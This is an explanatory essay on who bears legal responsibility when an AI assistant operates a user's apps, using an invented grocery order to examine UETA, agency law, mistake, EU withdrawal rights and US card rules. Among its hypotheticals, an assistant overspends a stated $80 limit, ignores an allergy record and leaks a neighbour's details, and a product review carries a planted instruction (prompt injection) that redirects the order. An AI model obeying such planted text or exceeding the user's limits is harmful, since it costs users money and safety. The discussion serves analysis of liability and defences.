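# Who is responsible when one AI assistant operates all of a user's apps

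## How does one assistant come to operate many apps, and who is involved?

An AI assistant that operates apps is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and carries it out inside other companies' apps and websites. Earlier voice assistants understood only fairly fixed commands. The assistants that phone and browser companies have released since 2025 accept loose phrasing, and they can order food, book a car, send a message or change a setting through the same apps the user would otherwise operate by hand. When one of these actions goes wrong, someone can lose money, be injured or have private information exposed, and the law has to settle who bears the loss.

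Ordinary online shopping is fairly simple, because a person looks at a price and presses a button. When an assistant does the shopping, more companies are involved. The user makes the request. The assistant maker is the company that offers the assistant, such as Apple with Siri, Google with Gemini, or Perplexity with Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant. The maker may license the underlying AI model from another company, the model provider, but the two roles can overlap. Apple developed the models behind its new Siri together with Google, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple shows how your apps can use Siri AI* (2026). The app provider is the company behind each app, website or online service that the assistant operates, including shops. A bank or card company moves the money. There may also be an outsider, someone the assistant's action harms who has no contract with any of the others.

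### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user picks up a phone and says: "Order my usual groceries, no more than $80, for tonight." (The example is invented, as is everything else about this user and this shop.)

The phone turns the speech into text and passes it to a language model, along with any context the assistant is allowed to use, such as past orders, calendar entries and notes. The model has to turn a vague request into exact instructions. "Usual" might mean the last order, or the things the user buys most often. The $80 might or might not include delivery and a tip. "Tonight" has to become a delivery slot. A human helper would probably ask about one of these. An assistant may ask too, but when it doesn't, the software decides for the user.

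Next the assistant picks an app. If the user has two grocery apps, the choice may depend on habit. At a question session for developers in June, for example, engineers from Apple (2026) explained that Siri learns which messaging app a person uses for a given colleague and keeps using it. The grocery app then searches its stock, fills a basket, and may offer a substitute if milk has run out. Its response goes back to the model, which proposes the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished or cannot continue. Finally the shop charges the card on file. Unless the payment is marked as involving the assistant, the bank sees a charge from a shop where its customer often buys.

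### Declared actions

Assistants can operate apps through declared actions or screen control. A declared action is a function with stated inputs and results that an app provider exposes for assistants to call. An example is "add this product to this basket".

On Apple's devices, the mechanism is App Intents, a set of programming tools that developers use to describe what their apps can do. The new Siri in iOS 27, the current iPhone software, works through it. *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (Niemeyer, 2026), presented by an Apple engineer, demonstrates the process on a toy messaging app. The developer first describes the app's contents, here contacts and messages, in a form that Siri can search, then adopts a ready-made template for the action, which Apple calls a schema. The template for sending a message expects a recipient and some text. When a user asks Siri to message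 someone, Siri finds the matching contact, fills in the fields and runs the app's own code without opening the app. Niemeyer described the division of labour this way: "Siri handles the language understanding. Your app focuses on the action." He was talking about engineering, not law, but anyone who has to assign blame for a mistake will want to know whether it happened in Siri's part of the process or the app's.

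The templates also limit what Siri can do, because Apple writes them and an app has to fit one to work fully with the new Siri. For shops and food-ordering apps, Apple's engineers pointed to a general search template. When a customer asks Siri to order a bicycle, Siri opens the marketplace app at its search function, and the customer does the rest by hand. If a grocery app used this template, our shopper would still go through the checkout and see the total.

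Android's equivalent is AppFunctions. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the developer marks the functions that assistants may use, the build tools generate a list of them, and Android indexes the list. An assistant with the necessary system permission can then look up, choose and run a function. As of May 2026, Google had opened the link between AppFunctions and Gemini only to trusted testers.

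The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, does the same job for services that run on servers rather than on the phone. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers actions, describes how the assistant's software asks a server for a list of its tools, with their names, descriptions and expected inputs. The software then calls a tool by name with the inputs filled in. In its shopping example, one call creates a basket and returns a basket number, which the model must include in later calls to add products.

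All three mechanisms leave the app provider considerable control. The provider decides which functions to offer, so a shop can let assistants fill baskets but reserve payment for humans. Each request arrives in a known form. MCP requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and allows them to ask for more information before carrying out a request.

The app provider does not receive the user's sentence. In the MCP shopping example, the call that adds an item carries a basket number and a product code but no budget. Unless the shop builds a field for a spending limit and the assistant fills it in, the shop does not receive the $80 limit. It then has no reason to think anything is wrong when it accepts an order for $214.

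### Screen control

Screen control needs no cooperation from the app's developer. The assistant operates the app much as a person would, by reading its screen and simulating taps or clicks. Google also offers this method, which McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, presented to Android developers as a way for Gemini to complete tasks in their apps "without any developer work needed". Gemini opens the app in a virtual phone that runs in the background, and the user can watch, stop the task or take over. Google started with a chosen set of food, grocery and ride-hailing apps. If an app already has a direct connection to Gemini, the assistant uses that instead, so two users who make the same request may have it carried out by different methods without knowing it.

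Comet works in a browser on the user's own computer. The federal appeals court that heard Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity explained, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. According to another law firm's account of the case, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and every request reaches Amazon from the user's browser.

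The best-known example in China is ByteDance's phone assistant Doubao, which several apps moved to block after its preview. Ma (2026) reported in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* that the consumer version carries out tasks across apps by combining simulated taps with supported tools. ByteDance still labels that function a beta.

An app provider can see much less of this than of a declared action. Amazon alleged that Comet's machine-generated requests resembled ordinary browser activity and that the tool sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). A shop that cannot tell the assistant from the customer cannot write a special rule for the assistant. It can only block traffic that looks suspicious, at the risk of shutting out real customers, or add another login check. The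 shop still controls its own pages, so its checkout page shows the assistant the same $214 total it would show the user, but the user may not be looking at it.

### Who controls what

| | With declared actions | With screen control |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user | The user |
| Interpretation | The assistant maker, with any model provider behind it | The same companies |
| Permissions | The user and the maker of the phone's software admit the assistant; the app provider chooses the functions | The user and the maker of the phone's software or browser; the app provider only if it can detect the assistant |
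| Confirmation step | The assistant maker, and the app provider if it asks for one | The assistant maker; the shop's checkout page helps only if a person sees it |
| Price data | The app provider, which sends the price as data | The app provider, but the assistant has to read the price correctly off the page |
| Logs | The app provider has the calls; the conversation stays on the assistant's side | The app provider has what may look like ordinary browsing; the rest stays on the assistant's side |

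The confirmation step requires the user to approve an action before it takes effect, and companies handle it very differently. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026) explains that the system on Apple's devices rates the risk of each action before running it, using fixed information about the type of action (deleting photos counts as risky) and the state of the phone at that moment. The system asks the user to confirm only when the rating is high. Apple also sets a minimum requirement in each template for checking that the phone is unlocked, which developers can make stricter but not looser.

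The MCP standard is less strict. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. Assistants may also use labels on the tools to decide when to ask the user. In an example on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a tool that a trusted server marks as read-only might run without asking, while one marked as destructive would need confirmation. The server's operator attaches these labels, so a shop's careless labeling could remove a safeguard on the user's phone. The standard therefore tells assistants to distrust labels unless they come from trusted servers.

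Google designed Gemini to ask for confirmation before making purchases, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, and to leave the last step of screen-control tasks, such as placing the order, to the user. But Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, warns that Gemini may misunderstand and end up "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission". It also tells users that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", though a court might not hold them to that.

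In a dispute, someone has to show what the user asked for and what the assistant did, and no single party is sure to have logs of both. Apple (2026) promises that when its servers handle a Siri request, they do not store the user's personal data or make it accessible to Apple. This is good for privacy, but it also means that Apple may have nothing to produce and that the record of the conversation may exist only in the user's own synced history. In Apple Developer Forums' *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked for a supported audit trail of Siri's actions, and an Apple engineer suggested asking in a different forum. Google has announced a view that will show which assistants were active, and which apps they used, over the last 24 hours, but many people would find a wrong charge on their card statement well after that.

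### How many people can use this, and how many do

The new Siri reached the public with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, the date reported in Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model. When Apple introduced the assistant in June, it described it as a beta for devices set to English, with more languages to follow. Apple said the assistant would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, though Mac users there would get it, and that in China it would have to wait for regulators. Google's screen control was even less widely available in mid-2026. It was limited to adults using English in the United States and South Korea, on Pixel 10 phones or Samsung's Galaxy S26 series, and Pixels were excluded in Korea. ByteDance launched the consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on the same day as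 iOS 27.

By late 2026 a great many people owned a device that could act in their apps, but far fewer bought things that way. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent*, published in May 2026, reports a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries by the consulting firm Accenture. Most were open to an AI agent's help with shopping, but only 9% were open to letting one buy independently within limits they had set. The publication, whose card-company publisher has a commercial interest in the answer, also puts purchases made through AI agents at about 0.4% of global online transactions and 0.2% of their value. These figures predate iOS 27, and the share may well have grown since, but the companies have also met resistance from shops. OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and had scaled it back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few conversations ended in a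 sale.

### Five ways for the grocery order to go wrong

Each of these versions starts from the same sentence about usual groceries and $80.

- **(A)** The assistant misreads the request and spends $214.
- **(B)** The shop's app reports a wrong price, and the assistant orders on the strength of it.
- **(C)** Someone has hidden a command to the assistant in a product review. The assistant follows it, and the order goes elsewhere.
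- **(D)** The user's phone holds a record of a nut allergy. The assistant ignores it, and the user eats the food and is injured.
- **(E)** The assistant sends a neighbour's private details to a courier firm.

Version C is an example of a planted instruction, which is text placed where the assistant will read it and written to make the assistant act against the user. Engineers usually call this prompt injection. It can happen on both routes, since a review may appear on a screen or come back as the result of a declared action. Apple distinguishes planted text that changes the details of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of a message, from planted text that causes a different action altogether. Google's help page lists a changed delivery address as one possible result. Apple's engineers told developers that researchers are still working on a solution, and that for now an app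 can only reduce the risk.

### The legal ideas that recur

A contract is an agreement that the law will enforce. The grocery shopper has one with the shop for each order, one with the assistant maker under the terms accepted at set-up, and one with the bank. A party that breaks a contract owes the other side compensation, often within limits that the contract sets. The neighbour in version E has no contract with any of them.

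A tort is a wrong that gives the injured person a claim whether or not there is a contract. The most common tort is negligence, where the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, failed to meet it, and so caused the harm.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. The main example here is the law on defective products. In principle, a person injured by a defective product must prove the defect and its link to the injury, but the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Strict liability is most clearly a possibility in Version D, if an assistant counts as a product.

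Pure economic loss is loss of money that does not come from injury to a person or damage to property. The extra $134 in version A and the money lost on groceries that went to someone else in version C are clear examples. American courts often refuse to award such losses in tort and limit the claimant to what the contract provides, so the contracts matter far more in versions A to C than in D. Version E doesn't fit well under any of these headings, because the neighbour may have lost no money and suffered no injury. The neighbour has to rely on privacy law or one of the narrower torts that protect private information.

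## Is the user bound by what the assistant agrees to?

The user is usually bound by what the assistant agrees to. If the assistant spends $214 on groceries after the user set a limit of $80, the shop can usually hold the user to the order, and it is up to the user to find a way to cancel it. A refund through the bank may return the money, but it does not settle whether the user still owes the shop. A claim against the assistant's maker is also separate from that question, because the maker is normally not a party to the sale.

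### Whose order is it?

American law starts from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws published in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, some with small changes. It is meant to stop people from escaping contracts merely because they are electronic, and it leaves the rest of contract law alone. It applies where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. A user who opens a shopping account and connects an assistant to it has plainly agreed to do so.

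Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses "to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without a person reviewing what it does. The word "agent" is misleading, because the drafters explained in their official comments that they meant a tool, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. An assistant that places an order without checking with the user easily fits the definition. If it only fills the basket and the user approves the total, a person has reviewed the purchase, and the case looks much like ordinary online shopping.

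Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So when the assistant calls the grocery app's order function and the app accepts automatically, a contract exists although nobody on either side has looked at the basket. A contract still needs an intention to make it, which the Act's official comment attributes to the programming and use of the machine.

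Section 9 determines whose contract it is. An electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and according to the comments, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. In the comments' example, an owner programs a computer to order goods when it receives certain stock information, and the resulting purchase order is the owner's. If the owner disputes the order, the other side can use any kind of evidence to prove whose act it was, including a login or other security procedure.

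The stock computer's owner chose the levels at which it would reorder, whereas the grocery shopper spoke one sentence and a company's model worked out the rest. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), by the law firm Proskauer, points out that the comment about "programming and use" seems to assume that the programmer and the user want the same thing, but a developer could program an assistant to favour a preferred retailer at the user's expense. Proskauer doubted that this would be enough to move liability away from the user, though a larger conflict might be. UETA's drafters also foresaw programs that act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition with that in mind, but for now the text favours holding the user responsible.

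New York has its own statute, which does not mention electronic agents. The federal E-SIGN Act does, and it protects contracts they make as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A court has to look to other law to decide whether that condition is met. Proskauer expects that a New York court might borrow from UETA.

### Undoing an error

Section 10 of UETA sets out three ways to handle a change or error that occurs in a transmission between the parties to a transaction.

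Paragraph (1) applies if the parties agreed on a security procedure for catching errors. If one side followed the procedure and the other did not, and the procedure would have caught the error, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of the faulty record, whether a person or a machine made the error.

Paragraph (2) is the consumer's right to cancel. Take a user who types 12 cartons of milk into a shop's website instead of 2. To cancel, the user must meet all of these conditions:

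1. The transaction is automated and involves an individual. A company that mistypes an order cannot use this paragraph.
2. The individual made the error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", here the shop's website.
3. That electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation screen that repeats the order is enough to defeat the claim.
4. On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other side about it and says that he or she did not intend to be bound.
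5. The individual takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the other side asks for that.
6. The individual has not used the goods or received any benefit from them.

Paragraph (4) forbids shops from removing this right in their terms. If neither of the first two routes applies, paragraph (3) leaves the matter to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract.

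### When the user's own assistant makes the error

Paragraph (2) applies to the mistyped milk order, but it is much less clear that it applies to version A of the grocery order, where the user asked for the right thing and their own assistant got it wrong.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, published by Stanford's law school, read paragraph (2) as allowing a customer to reverse a purchase, such as 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, if the assistant that made the error offered no way to prevent or correct it. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, takes a similar view and adds that the right exists "even if the user made the error". That has the statute backwards, because the user's own error is the only kind that paragraph (2) mentions.

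The drafters' comments weigh against the generous reading because they limit paragraph (2) to human error. They classify an error caused by an electronic agent as a "system error", which falls under paragraph (1) or else under the law of mistake. In an example close to version A, a buyer orders 100 widgets, and the buyer's own computer system changes the order to 1,000. The comments call this a "change", and nothing in them suggests that the buyer can cancel under paragraph (2).

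The statute's wording leaves the user some room, because an assistant is in a sense the electronic agent "of another person", the company that makes and runs it. Suppose the user says "get my usual" and the assistant, without asking, repeats last December's party order. The vague request might count as the individual's error, made in dealing with the company's program, which offered no chance to correct it. But the provision also requires the user to notify "the other person" and disown the record that person received. This only works if the company whose electronic agent the user dealt with also received the order. That is true when a shop's own assistant takes the order, but not when Siri or Gemini sends it to an unrelated grocer. The argument is also weaker in version A, where the user was not vague about the money.

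Maine's version of the paragraph, in the Maine Statutes, covers errors made in dealing with the electronic agent "of a person" rather than "of another person". A lawyer in Maine could therefore argue more easily that the user's own assistant counts, but would still have to show that the individual made the error.

The generous reading may also be unfair to the grocer. The drafters hoped that the right to cancel would encourage businesses to build confirmation screens. Under that reading, the grocer would lose the sale because another company's software lacked one. The grocer could respond by refusing machine orders that no person has confirmed, and perhaps it should. Stern and Greenwood add that if users can always reverse an assistant's errors, it is unclear when any purchase becomes final. They describe the section's implications as "largely untested". A court will probably prefer the narrow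 reading, because both the wording and the official comments support it.

Paragraph (1) may prove more useful to the shopper. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that assistants carry verifiable proof of who authorised them, and argues that this would be the digital equivalent of an agreed security procedure. If the order carried the user's $80 limit in that form, and the shop had agreed to check it but didn't, the user could avoid the $214 order even though a machine made the mistake. But this depends on shops agreeing to such a procedure.

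### Agency law

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as an employee who signs contracts for a firm. American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a systematic summary of the case law. The Restatement concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty instrument. UETA likewise treats such programs as tools.

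The company behind the assistant, however, can be an agent. Stern and Greenwood explain that whether it is one depends on the terms and on how the service works. If the company is an agent, the user (the "principal" in agency law) is bound only if the company had authority, which comes in two main forms.

Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. If the user set a limit of $80, the assistant has no actual authority to place an order for $214. It might have authority to place an order for $86 if the extra $6 was for delivery and the user had not said whether the limit included delivery.

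Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes that the agent has authority, provided the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The grocery shopper opened an account, saved a card, connected the assistant and perhaps paid for five earlier orders without complaint. A private limit does not help a principal against someone who had no way of knowing about it, and the grocer never saw the $80 limit, so the user is probably bound after all. With screen control, the shop may not realise that an assistant is involved, so it has no belief about anyone's authority. The user is probably still bound, because the login and saved card give the shop good reason to take the order as the user's own.

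Even if the assistant had no authority to act, the user can become bound by ratifying the act, which means adopting it afterwards. Someone who sees that the order came to $214 and puts the food in the fridge has probably ratified it. The user must know the important facts before ratifying, and cannot keep the cheap items while rejecting the rest of the order. Stern and Greenwood argue that a customer who had a real chance to correct an order and let it go through has arguably ratified it. A confirmation step therefore protects the shop and the assistant maker as well as the user.

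The tool and agent theories give different results when the shop has seen nothing from the user. Suppose the assistant buys from a shop where the user has no account, and the assistant maker handles the checkout. If the maker was an agent that exceeded its authority, the shop may have trouble showing apparent authority, and the user may not be bound. The shop could then claim against the maker, because under section 6.10 of the Restatement a person who purports to contract for someone else impliedly promises that the authority exists. If the assistant is only the user's tool, the user is bound and bears the loss first.

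### Mistake, and whose knowledge counts

Under section 10(3) of UETA, the user can still rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood summarise the American rule, section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A party can escape a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract, had a material effect that harmed that party, and was not a risk that party bore. In addition, the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The Restatement also allows relief where the other side's fault caused the mistake.

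Version A probably fails. The user might persuade a court that the $80 limit was basic and that an extra $134 is material. Risk is harder for the user, because a court might find that anyone who lets software shop for them accepts that it will sometimes get things wrong. The main obstacle is that the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake, since a $214 grocery order does not look like one.

A more unusual order would give the user a better chance of not being bound. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the assistant orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. A shop might well have reason to suspect an error if asked to send that much to a private home. Other safeguards also work best against absurd orders. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a customer's credit limit stopping an assistant from buying a rare book priced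 at $24 million. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also considers current practice robust, partly because banks can reverse payments. Both arguments are convincing for the book, but an order for $214 is well within most people's credit limit.

What the shop had reason to know is also hard to judge when its software accepts the order, because the shop's staff may not have noticed anything. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020).

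Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a fully automated program. Quoine's own software supplied much of the trading on the exchange. In April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update part of its systems, this software lost its market data and stopped placing orders. Without enough prices to work from, B2C2's program used a default that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set for that situation, and offered to sell the currency ether for 10 bitcoin each. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's system treated the offer price as real, so customers who had borrowed ether appeared to have too little security for their loans, and the system automatically bought ether on their accounts at the best price available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

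The court held by four to one that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, under which completed trades were irreversible. Quoine had argued that the buyers were mistaken and that B2C2 must be treated as knowing it. To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of the mistake. They answered no to both questions. The majority also thought that the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

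Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, so the court could undo the trades.

Mance's test suits AI assistants better. The majority thought it made sense to look at what the programmer knew because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. But nobody at Apple or Google decides in advance what an assistant should pay for a user's groceries. Suppose that in version B the grocery app mistakenly shows a total of 74 cents for a full basket, the assistant orders, and the shop wants to cancel. The user hasn't seen the price and no programmer ever considered it, so under the majority's approach it is hard to find anyone on the buyer's side who knew about the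 mistake. Under Mance's, the shop would probably win, because any reasonable customer who learned of the price would realise that it was wrong.

### Two newer sets of rules

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and has published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is a template for national legislation and has no force until a state enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on, and otherwise to the person who uses the system to carry out such actions. An unexpected result is not enough to defeat attribution. To identify the user, a court can consider, among other things, who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

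If the law attributes an automated action to the user, Article 8 then stops the other party from relying on it when the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The article covers programming errors, interference by third parties and unexpected actions by AI systems that are working as designed, but not a person's own typing errors. States can choose whether to enact it, and parties can agree to exclude it.

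The shopper in version A could argue that nobody would expect an assistant to spend $214 after being given a clear $80 limit, although published warnings about possible mistakes would weaken the argument. The second condition is harder to meet unless the order included the $80 limit, in which case the shop could hardly claim that it did not know.

The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform, goes further in the consumer's favour. It adopted its model rules in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025), but they are also only proposals. Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, explained two of the main provisions at an event summarised in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to ask the consumer to confirm an action, give them a chance to object to it,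 or let them opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions can be attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

In the institute's summary, this limit does not depend on what the shop knew. An order at more than two and a half times the stated budget seems likely to fall under it. The shop could then lose the sale without having done anything wrong, and Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University who spoke at the same event, questioned whether that was fair to traders. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, thought some provisions might go too far and hold back innovation. However, the rules also address suppliers' liability to third parties, according to the project page, *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, so the shop may not always have to bear the cost.

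Businesses may be able to settle this by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the institute has not adopted, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the purposes set in the contract, an action that the parties could not reasonably expect, or an action that departs from the settings the user chose. The third would cover a breach of an $80 spending limit without any argument about what people expect from AI. The draft is for contracts between businesses and notes that the terms would need adjusting for consumers.

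### The right to change one's mind

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a person who buys from a business online, or otherwise at a distance, can generally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove that a mistake was made. For goods, the period normally runs from delivery. The shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the consumer usually pays to send the goods back. If the shop failed to tell the consumer about the right, the period can last up to a year longer. Since June 2026, the directive has also required shops that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal function there. The United Kingdom kept a similar 14-day right in its 2013 consumer contracts regulations.

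Because the reason for cancelling is irrelevant, nobody has to decide whether the user, the assistant or the shop made the error. But the right to cancel does not cover goods that spoil quickly, so the grocery shopper could send back the coffee and washing powder but would have to keep the milk and vegetables. It also does not cover hotel rooms or car hire booked for particular dates, so it would not help a user whose assistant reserved a hotel in the wrong city.

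The directive also requires the shop to make sure that the consumer, when ordering, explicitly acknowledges that the order creates an obligation to pay. If the shop uses a button, the button must say so clearly. A consumer is not bound by the order if the shop ignores this rule, which may matter more as assistants take over the checkout. It is uncertain whether an assistant can give the acknowledgement for the user. If it can, no human may ever see the warning, but if it cannot, many automatic purchases in Europe would not bind the consumer. The European Law Institute concluded in a 2023 study that the main consumer directives were almost ready for automated decision-making and needed mostly minor adjustments, but a court could still find this question difficult.

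The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases. Many American shops accept returns anyway, and for a $214 order the shop's returns policy may help the user more than UETA.

### The grocery order under each set of rules

In version B, suppose the app reports a total of $74, the assistant orders on that basis, and the shop then charges $214, the correct price. The price message counts as the shop's act, just as the order counts as the user's. Moffatt v. Air Canada, a Canadian decision about an airline's chatbot, points in a similar direction. If the order and the shop's acceptance both said $74, that is the contract price. The shop will struggle to plead mistake because $74 is a believable total. If the final checkout page said $214 and the assistant accepted it because of the earlier figure, the user may be the mistaken party. But the shop's error caused that mistake, so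 the user has a stronger claim than in version A.

| | Version A: the assistant spends $214 despite an $80 limit | Version B: the app reports $74 and the shop charges $214 |
|---|---|---|
| UETA, sections 9, 10 and 14 | The order binds the user. The right to cancel probably does not apply, unless a court takes the generous reading. | The order binds the user, and the reported price binds the shop, subject to the law of mistake. |
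| US agency law, if the maker is an agent | The maker had no actual authority to spend $214, but apparent authority or ratification will probably bind the user. | The assistant had authority for an order at $74. Whether the user owes more depends on the final terms. |
| US law of mistake | The user probably loses, because the shop had no reason to know. | The user can hold the shop to $74, or plead a mistake that the shop caused. |
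| UNCITRAL Model Law, where a state has enacted it with article 8 | The user is bound unless the shop knew or should have known that the user did not expect the order. | The shop cannot disown its price if the user had no reason to doubt it. |
| European Law Institute model rules, if enacted | The user has a good case that the order is not attributable to him or her. | The assistant did what the user expected, so the dispute is about the price the shop gave. |
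| EU and UK right of withdrawal | The user can return the items that do not spoil quickly, usually at his or her own cost. | The user has the same right, in addition to any claim about the price. |

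## Who refunds a purchase the user did not want?

Someone who is charged $214 for groceries, $134 more than expected, will probably call the bank. An American bank has to investigate by a fixed deadline, and the customer often has the use of the money in the meantime. Hardly anyone would sue over $134, so the bank's decision is usually final in practice. The shop may still have a claim under the contract, but few shops will sue a customer over a grocery bill.

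Under payment law in both the United States and Europe, whether the bank must refund a payment depends first on whether the account holder permitted it. The bank normally has to refund a payment made by a thief, but an account holder who regrets their own payment has to take the matter up with the shop. If an assistant had permission to buy groceries and bought the wrong ones, the purchase fits neither case well. It was authorised but unintended, and under current American rules the user will usually get nothing back from the bank.

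### Debit cards and credit cards

The federal rules depend on how the user paid. Regulation E covers debit cards, bank transfers and apps that move money out of a bank account, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official comments on how to read them. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), caps debit losses. The rules on other errors are in the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* for debit payments and *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* for credit cards.

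| | Debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | Someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority, and the consumer gets no benefit | Someone other than the cardholder makes it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit |
| The user's maximum loss | $50 if the user reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss, and up to $500 after that. If the user does not report within 60 days of the statement, there is no cap on later payments that a report would have stopped | $50, and nothing if a stranger ordered online with only the card's details |
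| Wrong goods or wrong quantity | Not on the list of errors | A billing error, if the delivery differs from what the parties agreed |
| Time to report an error | 60 days from the statement | 60 days from the statement, in writing |
| Investigation | 10 business days, or up to 45 days (90 for shop purchases by debit card) if the bank credits the account provisionally | Two billing cycles and at most 90 days, during which the user need not pay the disputed sum |

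A bank cannot hold customers liable for more of an unauthorised debit because they were careless, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. It also cannot remove this protection in its terms.

### When the user gave someone access

Under the debit rules, a payment is not unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives the example of a family member or co-worker who does more than the consumer allowed, and says the consumer is "fully liable". So if a user lends a debit card to a brother to buy $80 of groceries and he spends $214, the user pays the full $214. The comment in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* reaches the same result for credit cards.

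Regulation E, in the text that Lexaris reproduces, defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which includes a brother but not software. The payment counts as authorised whether the user or the assistant's maker is treated as having made it. If the assistant is only a tool, the user made the payment, and nobody "other than the consumer" was involved. If the maker made the payment, it is an organisation that the user gave access to, so the exception applies.

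The user can still argue that the exception does not apply. The exception applies when the user hands over an "access device", which the CFPB defines as a card, code or other means of access to the consumer's account. In the grocery example, the shop has the card details and the assistant has only the user's login at the shop. The user could say that he or she never gave the maker access to the bank account, and that nobody had actual authority to spend more than $80. The bank would answer that a login which triggers a stored card is itself a means of access. The user's argument is weaker with a credit card, because apparent authority is enough there, and a history of orders through the same account will usually establish it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect assistants to test the limits of existing consumer laws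 and lead to litigation.

Notifying the bank works better as protection against the next mistake. After the $214 order, a user could tell the bank that the assistant no longer has permission to pay, and would not be liable if the maker then made another payment from the account. The bank might be unable to stop that payment, though, because it would see only a charge from the customer's usual shop.

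### The grocery order at the bank

In version A, the assistant spends $214 despite the $80 limit. If the user paid by debit card, the closest item on the list of errors is an "incorrect" transfer. The CFPB's comments suggest that a bank can check such a claim by comparing the payment with the sales receipt. The receipt and the bank statement both show $214, so the bank will find no error.

A user who paid by credit card might dispute the charge as a billing error, which covers goods "not accepted by the consumer" or not delivered as agreed. The second ground fails unless the user can escape the contract, because the shop delivered exactly what the assistant ordered. The first is a little more promising. The CFPB's example is a consumer who refuses a delivery because it doesn't match the contract, but the quoted words are broader. A user who refuses all $214 of groceries at the door has at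 least something to argue, unlike one who has put them in the fridge.

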